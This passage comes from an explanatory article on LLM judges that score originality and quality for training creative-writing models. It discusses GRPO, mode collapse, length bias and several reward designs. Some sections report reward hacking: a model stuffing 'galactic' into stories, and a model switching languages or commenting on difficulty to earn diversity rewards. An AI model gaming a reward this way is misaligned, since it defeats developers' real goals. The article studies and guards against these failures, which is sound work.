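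Other developers still use one overall score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 discussed each story's merits at length, then gave it a single score out of 100, which served as the reward. The average score rose by 39 points. When Qwen3-8B judged its own stories with the same prompt, training achieved only 8% of that gain, or about 3 points, before Claude's scores began to fall. A model's criticism of its own writing may be much less useful for training than a stronger model's criticism, although Qwen3-8B is a small model and the scores don't measure originality separately.

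### When every answer gets the top score

Wei and colleagues and Ye and Benton both trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

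Suppose a model writes four stories, and the judge gives each a 5 for originality and scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 for quality. The totals are 7, 8, 8 and 9, which differ from their average by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The quality scores alone differ from their average by the same amounts, so the originality score has no influence on training, even though it counts for half of the reward.

A judge like Tutone and colleagues', which gave every model-written story a 5 for originality, would always give all the stories in a group the same score. A less extreme judge can also do this often. If each story has an independent 90% chance of a top score, all eight stories in a group will get one 43% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 92%.

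Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in the other scores. If the totals are 10, 10, 10 and 9, the last story gets an advantage (A) of −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each. These values would be the same if the last story had scored 2. A one-point difference in quality that may be only noise can therefore affect training as much as a real failure. If all the totals are equal, the group provides no training signal.

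Developers have run into this problem. Huang and colleagues removed prompts on which the starting model scored very high, because it could learn little from them. They also widened the differences between high scores, which the judge had compressed, but this doesn't help when the scores are identical. When Ye and Benton used Qwen3-8B as its own judge, rewards in some runs were close to the maximum in later rounds, even after they had updated the judge's rubric with new feedback from Claude.

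### Rewarding the same story again and again

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect that the answers are alike. If a model writes the moths story eight times, the judge that rates originality separately still gives it a 5 each time. Each score is reasonable on its own, but someone who read all eight would find only one original story.

Training can encourage this repetition. If the model writes story *y* with probability p(y), its average reward is

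Σ p(y)R(y)

The model's average reward is highest when it writes only the story with the highest reward. If several stories share the top reward, writing a mixture of them gives no higher an average than writing just one. Training can therefore push a model towards a single plot even if the judge separates originality from quality perfectly.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect. The best solution then becomes

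p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Stories with equal rewards keep their original proportions. But with β = 0.2, a story that scores one point higher than another becomes about 148 times as likely relative to it as before.

Once the answers are alike, an originality score has fewer differences to measure. If all eight stories use the moths, an accurate judge gives them the same originality score, and training can only choose between their wordings. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where a model whose samples are too similar effectively explores only one solution. After GRPO training with eight samples per problem, a Qwen3 8B model first tuned for greater diversity did 4% better on a separate mathematics test than the standard version. This gain may not carry over to stories, which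 have no correct answer.

A reward for a whole group of responses can account for repetition among them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) takes this approach, making diversity the main goal and requiring only acceptable quality.

### Diversity and originality before and after training

The most detailed measurements are in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the versions from each stage of training. Each version generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including story writing from WritingPrompts.

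The original model's 16 stories were about as diverse as 6.9 completely different ones. That figure fell to about 2.6 for two fully trained versions, Think and Instruct. Yet the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, chose their stories over the original model's more than 97% of the time. Comparing stories in pairs would therefore show a great improvement but not the loss of variety.

The loss came mostly from an early stage. This table shows the change in diversity of meaning, averaged over all 15 tasks, in percentage points of the original model's diversity:

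| Version | Learning from example answers | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of several models) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity by imitating answers from two other models, before it learned from any preferences. Instruct lost another 23 points when it learned from preferences, some of which came from a GPT model acting as judge. This fits the idea that judges' preferences reduce diversity, but Instruct also had more diversity left to lose at that stage than Think did, and it learned from different data. The reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so it doesn't test how a judge's scores affect stories. The RL-Zero models, which went straight to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all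 of their story diversity, but the judge preferred their stories to the original model's only about half the time.

Some of the lost variety may have been bad writing. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety fell because models gave fewer wrong answers and how much because correct answers became more alike. When they counted only correct answers, about 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, compared with 38% on a programming test. They couldn't separate the two effects for stories.

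On the story task, training made Think's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A check of vocabulary alone would have suggested that training had made the model more creative. Some variety of content remained, since the stories still differed logically by another measure.

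Ye and Benton come closer to testing whether a judge's scores make a model's outputs more alike, because their reward was Claude's score alone. After the large rise in scores, further training led to *mode collapse*, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs, and they chose a stopping point by hand. This is direct evidence that optimising a judge's overall score can reduce variety. But mode collapse also occurred when they trained another model to plan AI safety experiments, so optimising any score given to single answers may cause it, whether or not the judge merges originality with quality.

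The 39-point gain also calls for caution because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes this problem in search systems. If researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search method, that method gets a perfect score by definition. Adding judges or varying the prompt helps only temporarily, because developers can build the same measures into their own systems and train against them. The article recommends comparing judges with fresh human ratings in every round of evaluation. It also notes that systems trained with a judge often improve by human standards.

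Wei and colleagues' greetings are an example. Trained evaluators, who worked separately from the research team, scored them from 1 to 3. "Fine-tuned" here means that the model had learned from example greetings:

| Criterion | Original model | Original model, then judge rewards | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, then judge rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.05 | 2.51 | 2.31 | 2.34 |
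| Creativity | 1.96 | 2.65 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Emotional resonance | 1.91 | 2.55 | 2.37 | 2.45 |
| Cultural fit | 2.05 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Content | 2.00 | 2.61 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

When training started from the original model, creativity rose by 0.69 points, more than any other score, although the reward was only a 0 or a 1. A merged reward therefore doesn't always reduce creativity as it improves polish. One reason may be that the judge's initial instructions were to look for sincere emotion instead of stock phrases, so a greeting with clichés could lose its reward. Greetings are also short, and judges tend to rate short texts better. When training started from the fine-tuned model, creativity was the only score that didn't rise, but its drop of 0.02 is too small to mean much.

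Wei and colleagues didn't measure how similar the trained model's greetings were to one another. The model's word choice became less predictable during training, but the Olmo stories show that varied wording can go with repetitive content. An evaluator who sees a fresh metaphor in one greeting may rate it creative even if the model uses the same metaphor in hundreds of others.

None of these studies isolates the effect of merging the two scores on diversity or originality. To do so, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with the same judge and prompts, changing only whether the reward merges the scores. People who don't know which copy wrote which story would then rate originality and quality, and the researchers would compare many stories from each prompt to measure diversity. The experiment would also need a copy rewarded for quality alone, because optimising any score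 that a judge gives to one answer at a time can cause repetition.

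## Ways to keep the two scores apart

The easiest precaution is to ask for the two scores in separate calls. The judge may still rate a response as more original because it is longer or more polished, so a designer may also have to correct the originality score or get it from another source. If the scores are used as a training reward, how they are combined also matters.

### Correcting for length

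A simple check is to measure how much of the variation in a judge's scores can be explained by length alone. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) did this for five judges' creativity scores on 680 ideas involving bricks and staplers. Length explained 43% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, 29% in GPT-5's and about 13% in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A rubric that controlled for length weakened the relationship but didn't remove it.

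Some of this may be legitimate, because longer ideas can be better ideas. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the analysis took human scores into account. It is therefore better to test whether length explains the difference between the judge and people:

J − H = a + b·L + error

A judge's length bias can be estimated from its scores, the average human scores and the lengths of the answers in standard deviations. If the length coefficient is above zero, the judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this method on simulated data with a built-in length bias, which its earlier checks of reliability and agreement had missed. The estimated coefficient was 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. The answers averaged 31.4 words with a standard deviation of 9.5,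 so correcting the score of a 50-word answer would lower it by about 0.45 points.

The correction fails if people share the judge's bias, because b is then close to zero. The correction can also be unnecessary. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), GPT-5's novelty ratings of machine-learning projects had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings, and its errors were practically unrelated to the length of the plan or the code. This may not hold for other tasks.

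Separating evidence collection from scoring seems to help only a little. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) reports that this caused a 5.81% drop in the correlation between length and one score, which measured how detailed an action plan was. That score should depend on length to some extent.

Cutting each answer to its core idea controls for length more thoroughly, and it greatly reduced GPT-4o's scores for its own answers. Domanti and colleagues also trimmed some of the students' answers, such as "as small bag" to "small bag", so that both groups' answers had the same form. The person cutting the answers needs a rule for what belongs to the idea and shouldn't know who wrote each answer. The method works poorly for stories, because a plot summary leaves out any originality in the voice, structure or imagery.

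### Comparing a story with a reference

A judge may find it easier to compare a story with a good example than to rate it alone. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, using the twelve *New Yorker* stories and the 36 model-written stories based on their plots. For each of the 14 tests of creative writing, the judge compared a model's story with the original in both orders, on a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". A model's story passed a test if it was rated, on average, no more than slightly worse than the original. The number of passes determined the ranking of the three model stories for each plot.

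Claude 3.5 put 75% of the pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 64% when it answered the original yes-or-no questions. But twelve plots with three stories each make only 36 pairs, so it agreed with the experts on 27 pairs instead of 23. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark that best matched the experts, apparently on the same stories, which would inflate the result. The number of steps on the scale also mattered. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.22 with five steps, −0.07 with three and 0.01 with seven.

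A judge could also score well here simply by ranking GPT-3.5 last. The experts had passed GPT-3.5's stories on far fewer tests than the other models' stories. If the experts ranked GPT-3.5 last for every plot, a judge that did the same and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right 83% of the time.

The design is a weak measure of originality in particular. All the stories for a plot share the reference's basic idea, so the comparison can't reward a new idea, and the ranking also depends on tests of pacing and coherence. Comparing stories with a reference can also favour those written in its style. Li and colleagues point out that if every story is far worse than the reference, they all get the lowest mark and the judge can't rank them.

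Rated examples can also serve as references. They helped judges rate engineering solutions but not short Persian texts, perhaps because the human ratings of the Persian texts were noisy.

### Scoring novelty against a pool of answers

Torrance's scorers compared each answer with a list of common ones, and a program can do something similar for stories. *GENIE* (2026) uses a pool of 3,404 stories that 21 models wrote from 50 prompts. For each prompt, a model writes questions about features such as setting, plot and perspective. Another model answers them for every story and rates how similar the answers are. The novelty of a story on one question is

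novelty = (1/n) · Σ (1 − similarity(a, aᵢ))

where a is the story's answer, aᵢ is the answer from story *i* in the pool, and n is the number of pool stories. Suppose the question is what the lighthouse keeper does on the last night, and in 60 of 68 pool stories the keeper climbs the stairs. If similarity is either 0 or 1, another stairs story has a novelty of 8/68, or 0.12, while the moths story has a novelty of 1. Better prose changes neither figure.

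To test this, the researchers changed one feature at a time in 100 model-written stories and also paraphrased the same stories without changing their content. They compared the results with several other measures. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, for three of them: *GENIE*, the Creativity Index (which looks for rare word sequences) and a reward model trained on *LitBench*, the collection of Reddit stories.

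| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Creativity Index | *LitBench* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New perspective | 1.01 | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.97 | −0.48 |
| New plot element | 0.71 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| New style | 0.38 | 1.43 | −1.53 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 1.29 | −0.94 |

*GENIE*'s score rose when the content changed but hardly moved when only the wording changed. The Creativity Index rose more for a paraphrase than for a new plot element.

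The researchers checked that the edits made the intended changes, but not whether readers found the new stories more original. Some of the stories were forced, such as one retold by a group of canned goods. A pool score is high for any unusual answer, sensible or not, so the researchers had to remove incoherent stories, which can get very high novelty scores. The score also depends on which stories are in the pool. In a pool of model-written stories, a plot that people have used for centuries counts as new if models seldom write it.

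Short ideas can be compared with a list of common uses. Moon and colleagues measured originality as the distance in meaning between an idea and such a list. A demanding prompt and varied personas raised this distance from 10.79 to 17.65 but lowered the judge's utility ratings, a loss that a single creativity score could have hidden.

### Judges fitted to one reader

Readers differ in what they have read, so a judge could learn one person's sense of originality instead of a panel's average. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained small Qwen models to predict individual experts' verdicts on the 48 stories from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. They used five questions about originality and flexibility, with three verdicts per question for each story, or 720 examples in total. The models also received a "curiosity score", which measures how much an expert's written explanation changes the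 model's prediction.

With this score, the largest model's agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for a version that learned to write the verdict and explanation itself. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.61. GPT-5 reached only 0.24 after seeing one example from the same expert. The model's κ was 0.51 on a question about original ideas that the researchers had left out of training.

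These figures may be inflated. The formula for the curiosity score uses the expert's explanation of the verdict the model has to predict, and an explanation usually reveals the verdict. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe the finished judge as working from the story and question, but don't say how it calculates the score without the explanation. They also number the experts from 1 to 3, although ten experts rated the stories, so one number probably stands for several people.

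Even a judge that closely matches a reader's ratings would reproduce that reader's halo effect, in which their opinion of a story's quality influences how original they rate it. To keep the scores apart, the reader would have to rate originality and quality separately on enough stories to train a judge for each.

### Learning from readers' upvotes

*LitBench* replaces raters with votes from WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They took several precautions:

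- Each story had at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals differed by at least 25%.
- The winner was the newer story, so it hadn't simply had more time to collect votes.
- The longer story won as often as the shorter one. Before this correction, it had won 65% of the time.

Without the length correction, a small reward model strongly preferred longer stories and reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 78% for the best models trained on the corrected pairs.

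The upvotes don't separate originality from quality, because each pair has a single label rather than a rating for each. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. So originality probably earns votes, as do clarity and entertainment, but the label doesn't show how much each contributed.

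In the editing test, the *LitBench* model lowered its scores for every kind of edit, and paraphrasing a story lowered its score more than adding a plot element did. *GENIE* attributes this to the edited stories being less pleasant to read. Whatever the cause, paraphrasing shouldn't lower an originality score, because the content stays the same.

The reward model is also less reliable for model-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories that the reward model had ranked highest and lowest. People chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. Researchers nevertheless use such models to measure creativity. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a reward model that predicts upvotes to compare models' creative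 abilities.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Suppose a designer now has separate originality and quality scores from 0 to 10. Here are four invented candidates for the lighthouse prompt:

| Candidate | Originality | Quality | Equal-weight average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lamp marries Tuesday and eats the stairs | 10 | 3 | **6.5** | 30 |
| B: the keeper teaches the gulls to miss her | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **36** |
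| C: the moths in jars, in a rough draft | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 35 |
| D: the stairs and the restless sea, beautifully written | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |

Ranking by quality alone selects D. Adding the two scores with equal weights selects A, which is strange but makes little sense. Multiplying them selects B, because a low score on either dimension lowers the product. Choosing the most original candidate that meets a quality threshold of 5 selects C.

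No choice of weights gives B or C the highest weighted sum. If originality has weight w, A scores 3 + 7w and D scores 10 − 9w. These are equal at w = 0.4375, where A and D both score 6.06, B scores 6.00 and C scores 5.88. At any other weight, either A or D is further ahead. A weighted sum can therefore rank an extreme candidate above every balanced one, whatever the weights.

The product has a different weakness because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 7 points to every score changes nothing about the stories, but A's product becomes 170 and B's 169. This matters for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero and can be negative. If the quality score is negative, multiplying it by a higher originality score lowers the reward, so the less original of two bad answers scores higher.

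Under the threshold rule, the winner depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold of 3 readmits A, and a threshold of 6 removes C and makes B the winner. An error of one point in C's quality score could do the same. The rule also gives no credit for quality above the threshold, so training a model with it doesn't reward writing better than the threshold requires.

None of these rules can separate scores that come from a single impression. A judge that mistakes polish for originality might give D an 8 for originality, and D would then win under all three rules.

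### Creative Preference Optimization

Several training methods therefore take novelty or diversity from a measurement instead of a judge's rating. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, started from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to creativity tests, with human ratings. They formed 42,058 pairs in which one response had a higher creativity rating than the other. Ordinary preference training gives every pair the same weight. Their method multiplies each pair's influence by

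λ_d·diversity + λ_n·novelty + λ_s·surprise + λ_q·quality

The four values (diversity, novelty, surprise and quality) describe the preferred response, and the designer sets the λ weights. Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from other preferred responses to the same prompt. Novelty compares how much the words within the response vary in meaning with how much the words within the other responses do. Surprise is the response's perplexity under another language model, and quality comes from a reward model.

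This method uses a weighted sum, but human raters still decide which response in each pair is better. Strange nonsense can't become a training target unless the raters preferred it, which limits the damage a poor novelty measure can do.

The trained models scored higher than GPT-4o and other existing models on automatic measures of novelty, diversity and surprise. They were trained on the same measures, so the scores don't show whether readers would find the texts more original. Ordinary preference training on the same human ratings also beat the existing models on these measures, so some of the gain came from the data. In a separate test, people compared pairs of sentence completions for creativity. The version trained on diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four baselines, and adding the quality signal made it slightly less successful. But the test had only about 16 comparisons for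 each of 20 model pairings, and it didn't ask about originality and quality separately.

The measures can easily mislead. Random words have high perplexity, so they count as surprising. The novelty formula doesn't account for the direction of the difference, so an unusually monotonous response can score as high as an unusually varied one. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even without being prompted to.

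### DARLING and rewards for being different

DARLING uses a product. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt. A reward model scored their quality, and a classifier trained on human labels decided which answers meant essentially the same thing. The reward for each answer is

reward = quality × (share of the other answers that differ from it)

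If five of the eight answers tell the stairs story, each of them differs from three of the other seven and keeps 3/7 of its quality score. If only one answer tells the moths story, it keeps its full score. This penalises repetition that a judge can't detect when scoring one answer at a time.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a comparison with DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). DivPO sets a quality threshold and takes the most diverse answer above it as the preferred one.

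| Further training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept it and also scored higher on quality. Language models judged both quality tests, so the gains may partly reflect the judges' preferences.

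The table doesn't show that a product is better than a threshold, because DivPO also uses a different training algorithm. Li and colleagues compared a product directly with a sum, after putting the two scores on the same scale. The sum gave 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2%, so the choice made little difference in this test. Whether rewards were divided by their standard deviation within each group mattered more. DARLING omits this step, which can magnify noise. When Li and colleagues restored it, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35.

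Answers can differ from one another without being original. Eight clichés would all keep their full quality scores if they were different clichés. In one example, the original Llama 3.3 70B recommended Amazon four times to someone shopping for a wallet. After training, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which is more varied but not very inventive. On creative writing, though, DARLING's clearest advantages were in a judge's ratings for being "interesting and original" and avoiding clichés.

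The choice of classifier also matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the model averaged only 3.59 distinct answers per prompt. On mathematics problems, it learned to earn the reward by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was. A classifier that compares meaning is harder to fool this way, but it would still count a nonsensical answer as distinct. Only a low quality score keeps the reward for such an answer down, so the quality model has to recognise nonsense.

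### Gates and penalties

A designer can also combine a sum with pass-or-fail checks. *CreativeGame* (2026), a system that generates computer games, gives a judge's creativity rating a weight of only 0.15, partly because GPT models tended to rate every game 7 out of 10. Most of the reward comes from measures such as whether the game's rules have changed, and the system penalizes cosmetic changes. A game that fails its runtime test loses half its reward but isn't ruled out. A broken game with a reward of 0.8 before the test would still beat a working one with 0.35.

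Penalties can also change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) first trained a Qwen model with *LitBench*'s reward model as the only reward. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

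The Dynalize method has another model read a sample of 32 answers every five steps and look for habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It writes a rule against each habit, and a judge takes 0.5 points off every later answer that breaks the rule. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The benchmark measures writing in general, so the result shows that the method reduces repetitive tricks but doesn't show that it separates originality from quality.

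Dynalize can only penalise a habit after it has appeared. Correcting the reward model instead didn't solve the problem. In a separate counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs illustrating the habits they had found, but the model trained with it then developed mostly different ones.

### An audit for a pipeline

A designer can check a pipeline before training with a modest set of human ratings:

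1. **Collect the ratings.** Take about 200 texts of the kind the judge will score, with several answers to each prompt. Include both human and model-written texts if the judge will compare them. Have at least three people rate originality and three others rate quality, so that one person's impression can't affect both scores.
2. **Compare the correlations.** The judge's originality score should follow human originality more closely than human quality, and should still follow it when human quality is held fixed. The judge's two scores shouldn't be much more strongly correlated than the human ones, after correction for noise. If the judge will choose between answers to the same prompt, calculate the correlations within prompts too.
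3. **Estimate the uncertainty.** With 200 independent texts, a correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences mean little. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws 5,000 random resamples of the responses to find the range of plausible values, including for the change in each judge's correlation with people when length is held constant. If there are several answers per prompt, it is safer to resample whole prompts.
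4. **Check for length.** Regress the difference between the judge's and people's originality scores on length, separately for human and model-written texts.
5. **Change the wording.** Polish, roughen, shorten and lengthen some of the texts without changing the idea. The originality score should stay nearly the same.
6. **Change the idea.** Replace a common idea with a rarer one at the same level of polish, and have people confirm both points. The originality score should rise. Then scramble some texts into nonsense, which should not earn a higher combined reward than the originals.

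The audit has to continue during training, because the model will produce texts that weren't in the first sample. Each round needs new human ratings of the model's latest answers. Someone also has to read many answers side by side, since reading one story at a time would not have shown that nearly all of them used the word "galactic".
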